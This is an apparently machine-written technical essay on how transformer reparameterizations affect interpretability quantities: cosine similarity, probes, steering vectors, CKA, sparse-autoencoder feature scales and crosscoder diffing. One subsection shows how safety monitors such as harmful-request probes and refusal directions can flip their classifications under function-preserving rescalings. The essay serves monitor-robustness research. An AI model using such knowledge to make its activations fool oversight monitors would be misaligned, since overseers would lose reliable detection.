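This finding is compatible with the rotation argument. Kurtosis is not invariant under rotation, nor should it be, because it measures how the activations line up with the axes. "Dimension 1,512" can therefore name something real about one set of stored weights and how they came about, but not a part of the function. A claim about behaviour has to treat the dimension as a direction that rotates with the stream. Zeroing coordinate 1,512 in the original model has the same effect as removing the corresponding direction in the rotated copy, but not the same effect as zeroing the copy's own coordinate 1,512.

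### What survives rotation

Attention heads have internal coordinates too. Function-preserving changes to these coordinates can mix a head's value dimensions freely, but if the model uses rotary position encoding, they cannot mix different pairs of query and key dimensions. *QuaRot* therefore merges its rotation of the values into the weights, but has to rotate queries and keys while the model runs.

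François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose building transformers directly on quantities that don't depend on these choices, such as the dot products between tokens' stream vectors and the products of paired attention matrices. They present a mathematical framework and have not tested it on benchmarks. The table follows from the definitions and assumes that the gains are already folded in:

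| Quantity | Stream rotated | Head's internal dimensions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of the stream | changes | unchanged |
| One coordinate of a head's value vector | unchanged | changes |
| Dot product of two stream vectors | unchanged | unchanged |
| Entries of W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O | change | unchanged |
| Singular values of these products | unchanged | unchanged |
| Projection of the stream onto a named direction | unchanged | unchanged |

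A *named direction* is one that the model or the data define, such as the output head's column for a token or the vector that an MLP neuron writes. It rotates with the residual stream. With rotary encoding, W_QW_Kᵀ describes only how a token attends to itself. For two tokens a fixed distance apart, the corresponding matrix is W_QRW_Kᵀ, where R is the rotation for that distance, and it has the same invariance.

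Multiplying W_QW_Kᵀ by the embedding matrix on the left and by its transpose on the right gives a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. Its entries don't change under either transformation, because tokens don't depend on the choice of stream coordinates.

### Weight folding as a gauge choice

Interpretability libraries commonly make two gauge choices when they load a model's weights. They fold the normalization gains into the next matrices, as in the first step of the rotation, and centre the matrices that write to the residual stream. *SliceGPT* prepares LayerNorm models for rotation in the same way.

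Folding multiplies the gains into the next matrix, which removes the freedom to divide scale between them. Gains of (2, 1) with weights (1, 1) give the same output as gains of (1, 1) with weights (2, 1), but the weights have different norms. After folding, both versions have weights (2, 1).

Weights that write to the residual stream are centred because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates. A neuron that writes (5, 3) to a two-dimensional stream has the same effect as one that writes (1, −1), since subtracting the mean of 4 from the first gives the second, but their norms are 5.83 and 1.41. Centring replaces both with (1, −1), so a comparison of norms no longer includes a component that LayerNorm removes before every later layer. Libraries often centre the output head as well, which removes a constant that has no effect on the softmax.

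None of this fixes the rotation of the stream, the internal dimensions of attention heads or the scale of MLP neurons. An analyst could fix the rotation by using principal components as the axes. Dimension 1,512 would then be the 1,512th largest component, which is the same in every rotated copy, apart from its sign, if no two components are equally large. But the components depend on the sample text and the layer. Ashkboos and colleagues found that they differ so much between layers that *SliceGPT* needs a separate rotation for each, with an extra matrix on the residual connection to translate between them.

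### Should interpretability avoid coordinates altogether?

John Wentworth's *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* treats a network as a chain of layers and allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer, including nonlinear ones, as long as the next layer undoes it. An interpretability method should then assign the same meaning to the same structure in every coordinate system.

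Near any given input, a layer behaves like its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Changing coordinates before and after the layer multiplies this matrix by arbitrary invertible matrices, which can turn it into any other matrix of the same shape and rank. The rank is therefore the only local property of the layer that meets the invariance requirement. It shows whether the layer passes its information through fewer numbers, such as 22 instead of 512.

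Across multiple inputs, topology is also independent of the coordinates, for instance whether the inputs that give a certain output form a line or a circle. But sparsity depends on the coordinates, because some choice of them makes every layer sparse. Wentworth concludes that interpretability needs a narrower set of transformations, and considers the data, the initialization and the training process as possible sources of preferred coordinates.

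Commenters offered three ways to narrow the set:

- Activation functions such as ReLU act on one neuron at a time, so they already privilege a basis. Wentworth replied that this isn't enough once nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed.
- The matrix of average products between activations has eigenvectors that could serve as natural axes. This works for rotations, as with principal components, but not for general stretching.
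- The allowed changes could be limited to those that leave a neural network of the same kind. The question then becomes one of *identifiability*, a term from statistics for whether a function determines its parameters. ReLU networks are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, except on a set of parameters with zero volume. The commenter warned that training may push real networks towards this set, since pruning them is so easy.

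The identifiability reply is the most useful for existing models because it requires invariance only under the symmetries of a particular architecture, not under every conceivable change of coordinates. In a transformer, those symmetries can mix residual stream coordinates but not MLP neurons. A claim that only a few MLP neurons are active on an input is therefore meaningful in a way that the same claim about stream coordinates is not. Wentworth's argument still applies to descriptions meant to carry over to a different architecture.

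### The Interaction Basis

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) tried to construct preferred coordinates from the network's computation. They argue that parameters with no effect on the output hide the structure researchers are looking for, so a description invariant to such redundancy should be easier to interpret. Their *Interaction Basis* is invariant to any invertible linear change of a layer's activations, provided certain eigenvectors are unique.

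The companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), gives a practical version that starts at the output and works backwards. In each layer it does the following:

1. Rotate the activations onto their principal components, drop those that barely vary, and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Measure how strongly the features of the next layer respond to each direction. Rotate onto the directions that best separate strong responses from weak ones, drop those with almost no effect, and scale the others by their effect.

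To see why both steps matter, suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances 4 and 1, and the next layer has sensitivity 1 to both. Principal components rank the first activation higher. Multiplying the second activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the variances to 4 and 100, which reverses the ranking. But the squared sensitivity to the second activation falls by a factor of 100, so variance times squared sensitivity is still 4 and 1.

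On small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the method needed fewer connections between features than principal components did to preserve accuracy, in every layer and for all five random seeds. It also isolated one direction that separates animals from vehicles almost as well as the full network does. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the direction affects the output, but the improvement is unsurprising because the intervention supplies part of the right answer.

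Results were mixed for transformers trained on modular addition. The new basis excluded irrelevant directions better, leaving about 3 in the middle layer across five models, compared with about 14 for principal components. But its features were not clearly simpler, and connections through the MLP were sparser in only three of the five models.

In GPT-2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and principal component analysis found these too. Most of the other directions were hard to interpret. Researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight, noisy advantage. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models, and they found the features of sparse autoencoders easier to interpret.

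One possible reason is that the Interaction Basis allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions. If a language model represents more features than that, no choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate, even if the choice is invariant.

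## Cosine similarity, probes and steering vectors

Researchers who don't trust single coordinates often work with directions instead. They compare two activation vectors by the angle between them, detect a concept by projecting activations onto a direction, or change a model's behaviour by adding a vector while it runs. They usually measure the angle by *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change it, but stretching some axes more than others can change it. So cosine similarity is invariant only where function-preserving transformations cannot stretch the space unevenly.

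### Arbitrary similarities in recommender models

The clearest failure comes from Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They study a recommender model with a data matrix X that has one row per user and one column per item. The model learns matrices A and B, each with one row per item and k columns, so that XABᵀ is close to X. A row of B is an item's embedding, a row of XA is a user's, and their dot product predicts the user's interest in the item. One common training objective is

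‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖².

Both terms of the loss depend on A and B only through ABᵀ. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ gives the same product, ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ, so the loss and every prediction stay the same. But the dot products between items change from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ. Dividing by the embeddings' lengths, as cosine similarity does, doesn't undo this change, because it rescales each embedding as a whole, whereas D rescales each axis separately.

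| | Original | First item axis × 3 | Second item axis × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two item embeddings | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (1, 3), (1, −3) |
| User embedding | (2, 1) | (0.67, 1) | (2, 0.33) |
| Predicted interest | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Cosine between the items | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

If k equals the number of items, the best ABᵀ has the form VSVᵀ, where V is orthogonal and S is diagonal. One way to factor it is A = VS and B = V. The rows of B are then perpendicular, so the cosine similarity between any two different items is zero.

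Another common objective replaces the second term with λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalizes the two factors separately. Its solutions differ only by rotations, which don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. Their proposed remedies include training directly on cosine similarity and comparing rows of XABᵀ, which don't depend on D.

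*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. It argues that if training keeps every item embedding at length 1, a D that scales the axes unequally would break that constraint. Normalizing after training is too late, because D has already changed the angles. The proof overlooks that changes on different axes can cancel. For example, the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) when the first axis stretches by a factor of 1.22 and the second shrinks by a factor of 0.71. Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. With many items in varied positions, an unequal scaling can't preserve every length, so the constraint normally works.

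### Trained networks

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested the same idea on small image classifiers by multiplying the last hidden representation h by an invertible matrix D and replacing the classifier's weights W with WD⁻¹. All predictions stayed the same, and the logits changed by only about 0.00001.

| Network | Average change in cosine | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours |
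|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, Digits | 0.133 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.050 | 0.72 |
| The same convolutional network, largest stretch 20 times the smallest | 0.081 | 0.63 |

The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists, so 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten stayed and 16% were replaced. Cain reads it as about 28% of neighbours changing. In the last row, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of images.

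These experiments allow more transformations than most architectures do. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues work out which matrices can pass through each activation function. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder neurons or rescale them by positive factors can do so. A layer that ends in ReLU therefore can't produce Dh for a general D without an extra matrix after it. Rescaling neurons is enough to change cosines, so Cain's conclusion still holds for such layers, but for a smaller set of transformations.

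### Where cosines are safe in a transformer

In a language model with RMSNorm, a reparameterization can rotate the residual stream but not stretch it unevenly, so cosines between stream vectors are invariant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that whether cosines are invariant depends on where an analyst reads the activations. The table combines the paper's results for attention with conclusions that follow from the symmetries of the model's other parts.

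| Vectors being compared | Freedom that affects angles | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | none | invariant |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | the mean of the coordinates | invariant after centring |
| Layer inputs, after the gains | uneven stretching | invariant after folding the gains |
| Hidden neurons of a SwiGLU layer | each neuron's scale and sign | not invariant |
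| Queries or keys, rotary encoding | each coordinate pair's scale | not invariant |
| Values in an attention head | any invertible mixing | not invariant |

In a model with LayerNorm, centring can reverse a comparison. For example, the stream vectors (5, 3) and (3, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.88, but centring turns them into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. An analyst who doesn't centre the weights could call two vectors similar when the model processes them as opposites.

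The gains can change cosines in the layer's input because they act after normalization. For example, the normalized vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but gains of (2, 1) turn them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. If the next matrix absorbs the gains, the cosine is 0 again. Rotating the stream and then choosing new gains can stretch the layer's input along any set of perpendicular directions, so cosines there can correspond to any inner product, although cosines in the stream itself can't change.

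Inside attention heads, the choice of coordinates can even affect the output of tools built on cosines. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two copies of a model with the same function can discard different tokens, and so may behave differently once KeyDiff is running. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by

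d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the model's queries q. This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other. If the keys shrink, the queries grow to match, so d stays the same.

### Monitors that read activations

Safety monitors often rely on directions in a model's activation space. A linear probe, for example, can flag harmful requests. A *refusal direction* separates prompts that a model refuses from those it answers, and a *persona direction* does the same for a character trait such as sycophancy.

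For example, suppose several monitors read the same two activations. The activations average (1, 1) on harmful prompts and (−1, −1) on harmless ones. Within each group, they vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. A new prompt gives (−2, 1). In a second copy of the model, a function-preserving transformation has multiplied the second activation by 10, as can happen to a SwiGLU neuron. The analyst fits each monitor separately on each copy. In the first four rows of the table, a positive score classifies the prompt as harmful.

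| Monitor | Original | Second activation × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe with a penalty | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Projection onto the difference of means | −0.71 | 9.75 |
| Covariance-corrected difference of means | 1 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the harmless mean | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The first probe uses least squares to predict 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Its weights change from (0.11, 0.44) to (0.11, 0.044), which exactly offsets the larger activation. The second probe adds a penalty of 5 times the sum of the squared weights. Because the second activation is now larger, it can have the same effect with a smaller weight, which reduces the penalty. It therefore has more influence on the prediction, and the probe's classification of the prompt changes from harmless to harmful.

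The difference of means changes from (2, 2) in the original to (2, 20) in the copy, so the second activation dominates the projection. Refusal and persona monitors that use this direction have the same problem. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects the problem, giving (0.5, 2) in the original and (0.5, 0.2) in the copy. The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the same correction to measure how far a prompt is from an average, relative to the normal variation in each direction.

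A new threshold can't fix the projection, because the order of the prompts changes too. A prompt at (1, −1) scores 0 in the original, above the first prompt's −0.71, but −9.85 in the copy, below the first prompt's 9.75. If the copies differ only by a rotation, all five monitors and their thresholds are unaffected. If every activation grows by the same factor, the projection does too, so recalibrating the threshold is enough. Most refusal and persona directions come from the residual stream, where these milder cases apply. However, a direction saved from one copy has to be rotated with the model, or refitted, before it works on another.

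### Steering coefficients

A steering vector v changes the activations from h to h + αv, where α is the steering coefficient. In the example, adding the full difference of means has the same effect in the original and the copy, because (2, 20) in the copy corresponds to (2, 2) in the original. Many methods first scale the vector to length 1, so the same coefficient no longer has the same effect in both. A coefficient of 2.83 then adds the full difference in the original but only 14% of it in the copy.

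Using a probe's weights as a steering vector is worse. The unpenalized probe gives identical scores in both copies, but adding its weights moves the original along (0.11, 0.44) and the copy along (0.11, 0.0044), measured in the original's units. The directions differ because probe weights transform inversely to activations. If an invertible matrix A maps each activation h to Ah, a difference of means v becomes Av, but the probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert every probe into a steering vector consistently under all such maps unless the analyst also chooses an inner product.

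Deleting a direction from an activation also requires an inner product, to define which part of the activation is perpendicular to that direction. Yao and colleagues note that the best-known work on refusal directions uses the same difference of means to cause refusals, by adding it at its original length, and to prevent them, by deleting its direction. Both interventions work, but only the addition depends on the vector's length.

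For steering in the residual stream, the main concern is overall scale. If the stream doubles, RMSNorm nearly cancels the change, so a steering vector added with the same coefficient has about half the effect. The coefficient's meaning also depends on the method. Contrastive Activation Addition equalizes vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, even though the stream grows with depth. Activation Addition doesn't normalize its vectors. Inference-Time Intervention multiplies a unit vector by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so the step grows with the stream and the coefficient keeps its meaning.

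### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, try to derive the right inner product from the meanings of words. A language model gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ), where λ is the final vector for the context and γ is the word's output vector. Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible A, leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine the angles between output vectors.

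Their principle is that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. They also assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This still leaves as many free numbers as the vectors have dimensions, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting them. The simplest choice gives the *causal inner product*

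⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Under A it becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, so the A's cancel and the inner product is invariant. It also turns a direction between words into a steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ.

In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. Adding the gender vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In contexts that call for "king", adding it raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those of "King" against "king". This last result isn't independent evidence, because the logits are linear in λ and the change in the log-odds therefore equals the steering strength times the causal inner product of the gender direction and the difference between the two words' vectors.

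The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, but not in Gemma-2B. So even if plain cosines between output vectors are meaningful in one model, an analyst can't assume they will be in another.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the evidence for the causal inner product. It finds similar geometry for categories made of random words, and even for an untrained output matrix. The vectors for joy words are nearly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although one might expect them to point the opposite way. The proposed explanation is that multiplying by the inverse covariance pushes the vocabulary's vectors towards being perpendicular, and that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

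The result for joy and sadness is less damaging than the one for random categories, because joy and sadness need not be opposites. Some contexts make words for both more likely. But if random concepts also pass the test, near-perpendicularity is weak evidence of what a model has learned. *When Language Representations Interact* finds that language concepts are largely separable under this inner product in three multilingual models. Invariance makes that result reproducible across copies of a model, but a comparison with random concepts is needed to show whether it is informative.

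All three of the original authors have since moved away from a fixed inner product. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that steering should be judged by changes in probabilities, since a logit difference can stay constant while the probabilities shift a great deal. Their *dual steering* replaces the vocabulary-wide covariance with Cov(γ | λ), which weights each word by its current probability. For a probe β, each small step Δλ solves

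Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ.

This step is invariant under A. But when the model is confident, the covariance matrix is nearly singular, so the practical algorithm adds a constant to its diagonal and fixes the length of each step. Both changes make the result depend on scale again. In Gemma-3-4B, dual steering still disturbed unrelated words less than adding the probe directly did. The theory covers only the final layer. *FishBack* (2026) extends the metric to earlier layers by using JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian of the layers in between and H is the covariance at the output.

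### Comparing whole representations with CCA and CKA

Researchers often compare two layers or models using a similarity index with built-in invariance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations in each representation that correlate most strongly with each other. It is invariant to any invertible linear map. SVCCA discards directions with little variance before applying CCA. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that this step loses the general invariance, because stretching a representation changes which directions are discarded.

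CKA, already mentioned as a model fingerprint, is invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where each row of X and Y is an input, each column is a feature with mean zero, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. If X has two uncorrelated features of equal variance and Y is the same except that one feature is ten times larger, CKA is 0.71, while CCA gives a perfect match. *POUR* (2025) shows that mild uneven scaling has little effect on CKA. In this example, a stretch of 10% lowers it only to 0.996.

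CCA's wider invariance makes it uninformative when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, because an invertible linear map can then normally turn one set of activations into any other. With 100 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, any index that is invariant to all such maps would score almost every pair of models as identical. Even with enough data, CCA can discard useful information by ignoring how much variance each direction explains. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes linear CKA as resembling CCA weighted by that variance. CKA revealed consistent relationships between the layers of convolutional networks trained from different random starts, whereas CCA and SVCCA did not. The paper also describes mutual information, which is invariant to every invertible map, including nonlinear ones, as useless for comparing representations.

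CKA can be too invariant as well. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is a rotation, so it leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network needs. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) makes this objection and instead connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. If the combined network remains accurate, the representations are compatible. The researcher chooses the invariance by deciding which transformations the connecting layer can perform.

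Godfrey and colleagues base this choice on the architecture. For ReLU layers, they allow only reordering and positive rescaling, and they design a version of CKA with the same invariance. When they stitched convolutional networks together under this restriction, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. A general linear connection preserved noticeably more accuracy, so reordering and rescaling account for only part of the difference between independently trained networks.

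## The strength of sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without the labelled examples of a concept that a probe requires. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands, and gives each feature in the sum a strength. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, then use it to monitor or steer the model. But the strengths have no natural unit, because the autoencoder has a scale symmetry separate from those of the language model.

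### One free scale per feature

Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) and x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

and training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two.

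Each feature is a hidden ReLU neuron, so rescaling it by c multiplies fᵢ by c and divides dᵢ by c without changing the reconstruction. Suppose a feature has to contribute a vector of length 3:

| Activation | Decoder norm | Length contributed | L1 penalty | Penalty weighted by decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3λ | 3λ |
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 0.3λ | 3λ |
| 0.003 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.003λ | 3λ |

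If the decoder norms are unconstrained, training can shrink the L1 penalty towards zero without switching off any features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) both point this out.

There are two standard fixes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) holds every decoder direction at length 1, which sets the scale by convention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) leaves the norms free and changes the penalty to λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. The product fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector feature i contributes, so rescaling doesn't change it.

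Both repairs have the same best solution. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector and bias by its decoder norm, and dividing its decoder direction by that norm, gives a unit-norm dictionary with the same reconstructions and the same penalty. Anthropic makes this conversion after training. Any advantage of the weighted penalty must therefore come from how it affects training. Anthropic considers this penalty the most important change in its 2024 recipe, but didn't test every change separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, with the weighted penalty, one earlier design had a similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy and no longer needed resets for features that had stopped activating.

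Neither fix removes the dependence on input size. If a unit-norm feature should contribute a length a, minimizing (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, the penalty shrinks a length of 3 by 17% but a length of 30 by only 2%. Anthropic scales the inputs to an average length of √n, where n is the number of coordinates, so that λ means the same thing for models of different sizes.

### Newer designs

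Newer autoencoders mostly limit how many features are active, not the sum of their activations. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so that k are active per input on average. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds its own learned threshold, and the training loss penalizes the number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

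JumpReLU keeps the scale symmetry, because multiplying a feature's activation and threshold by c does not change which features are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still fixed decoder norms at 1 in their experiments, but later found that removing this constraint did not change the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

TopK breaks the symmetry. Suppose k = 1 and two features with unit-norm decoder vectors have activations of 3 and 2. TopK keeps the first. If we double the second feature's activation and halve its decoder vector, the activations become 3 and 4, TopK keeps the second, and the reconstruction changes. Ranking features by fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ restores the symmetry. The same problem arises when researchers replace BatchTopK with a single threshold for all features after training, as *Sparse but Wrong* describes.

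Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) combines JumpReLU with a penalty proportional to tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖), which levels off. The tanh is 0.38 for a contribution of length 0.1 and about 1 for lengths of both 1 and 10. The table follows from the definitions, plus the assumption in the last column that the biases and thresholds grow with the inputs.

| Penalty or rule | One feature's activation × c, decoder ÷ c | All inputs × c |
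|---|---|---|
| L1 | that feature's share × c | × c |
| L1 weighted by decoder norm | unchanged | × c |
| Tanh penalty | unchanged | changes |
| Number of active features, JumpReLU | unchanged | unchanged |
| Features kept by TopK | can change | unchanged |

JumpReLU training depends on the size of the inputs, even though its sparsity penalty only counts active features. Scaling the inputs up by a factor of c multiplies the reconstruction error by c², so the same λ gives the penalty less weight relative to the error.

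### Thresholds, rankings and steering strengths

A monitor might raise an alarm when a feature exceeds a threshold, or list the most active features on a prompt. Both results depend on the decoder norms. Here are two features on one prompt:

| Feature | Activation | Decoder norm | Activation after conversion to unit norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Politeness | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

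Before the conversion, politeness is the top feature and the harmful-instructions feature is below a threshold of 1. Afterwards, the harmful-instructions feature is the top feature and exceeds the threshold. The conversion also affects steering. Setting the harmful-instructions feature to 10 contributes a vector of length 40 before the conversion and 10 after it. The texts that activate each feature most strongly stay the same, because the conversion multiplies all of that feature's activations by c.

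Input normalization matters just as much. Anthropic scales activations to an average length of √n, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale them to a mean squared length of 1. For a residual stream with n = 4,096 coordinates, the first convention makes activations about 64 times larger. "Active above 0.1" then means above roughly 0.16% of a typical vector's length in one dictionary and 10% in the other. Even without a number, "active" can mean different things for different features, because in some dictionaries, such as those in *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own threshold.

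Thresholds and steering strengths are comparable across dictionaries only if researchers state the decoder norm and the input scaling. For steering, they also have to convert the vector back to the model's own units.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead give the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation on a sample of text, so c cancels. But equal multiples can have different effects. When they asked a chat model how to make cheese, a multiple of 1 was enough for a harmful-request feature to trigger an initial refusal, while a feature for stereotypes worked best at 5.

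A single scale factor for the inputs is not always enough. In the residual stream, a rotation preserves lengths, so a rotated dictionary works equally well on a rotated model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained autoencoders on attention activations just before the output matrix. There, any invertible mixing of a head's value dimensions preserves the model's function. If one of these dimensions is scaled up tenfold, its squared error grows a hundredfold, and training may find different features.

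### Crosscoders and relative decoder norms

Fine-tuning can introduce unwanted behaviour, so safety researchers want to know which concepts a fine-tuned model has that its base model lacks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train one dictionary on both models. In a *crosscoder*, each feature has a single activation, computed from both models' activations, but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base decoder should shrink to zero. Minder and colleagues measure this by

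Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

They call a feature "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is at most 0.1. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders apply this test only after training. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a million features and found three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model. Most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable.

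Rescaling a feature by c divides both of its decoder norms by c, so Δ doesn't change. A unit-norm rule has to apply to the two decoder vectors together, because setting each to length 1 would make every Δ equal to 0.5. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives a crosscoder loss with a plain L1 penalty, which controls sparsity only if something also constrains the decoder norms.

Δ depends on each model's activation scale. Let r be the base norm divided by the chat norm. When r is at most 1, Δ = 1 − r/2. If the chat model's activations all grow by a factor s, its decoder vectors must also grow by s to reconstruct them, and r falls to r/s. This ignores the penalty's effect on the norms.

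| Base norm ÷ chat norm | Δ | Δ if chat activations are 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first feature leaves the shared group and the second becomes chat-only. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, which moved the whole distribution of Δ to the right. They interpret this as the chat model amplifying shared representations. But if the amplification is uniform, RMSNorm nearly cancels it.

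Scale can also determine which features the crosscoder learns. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and a chat-specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The crosscoder learns the shared feature because it reduces the total error more (1.2 versus 1.0). If the chat activations double, errors in the chat model count four times as much, and the crosscoder learns the chat-specific feature instead (4.0 versus 3.0).

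Normalizing each model's activations separately removes any uniform difference in scale between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) scales both models' activations to the same median length. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* also tests autoencoders trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Normalization is even more important for these autoencoders, because if the fine-tuned model's activations are uniformly 10% larger, the difference includes all of the base model's activations at a tenth of their size.

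### False chat-only features

The sparsity penalty can also make shared features look chat-only, even when both models have the same scale. The usual crosscoder penalty is λf(‖d_chat‖ + ‖d_base‖). In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that adding the norms separately encourages features that belong to one model. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this can mislabel shared features.

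In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak but real base direction. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, so Δ should be 0.85. With squared error and λ = 2, the penalty shortens each contribution by up to 1. The chat length falls to 2 and the base length to 0, so Δ becomes 1. A penalty on the joint norm √(‖d_chat‖² + ‖d_base‖²) would shrink both lengths by the same proportion, to 2.04 and 0.61, and leave Δ at 0.85.

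In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two separate ones, so it doesn't favour the shared feature, which is the correct description. BatchTopK does, because it counts the shared feature as one active feature and the separate features as two. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so not every pair is a single concept wrongly split in two.

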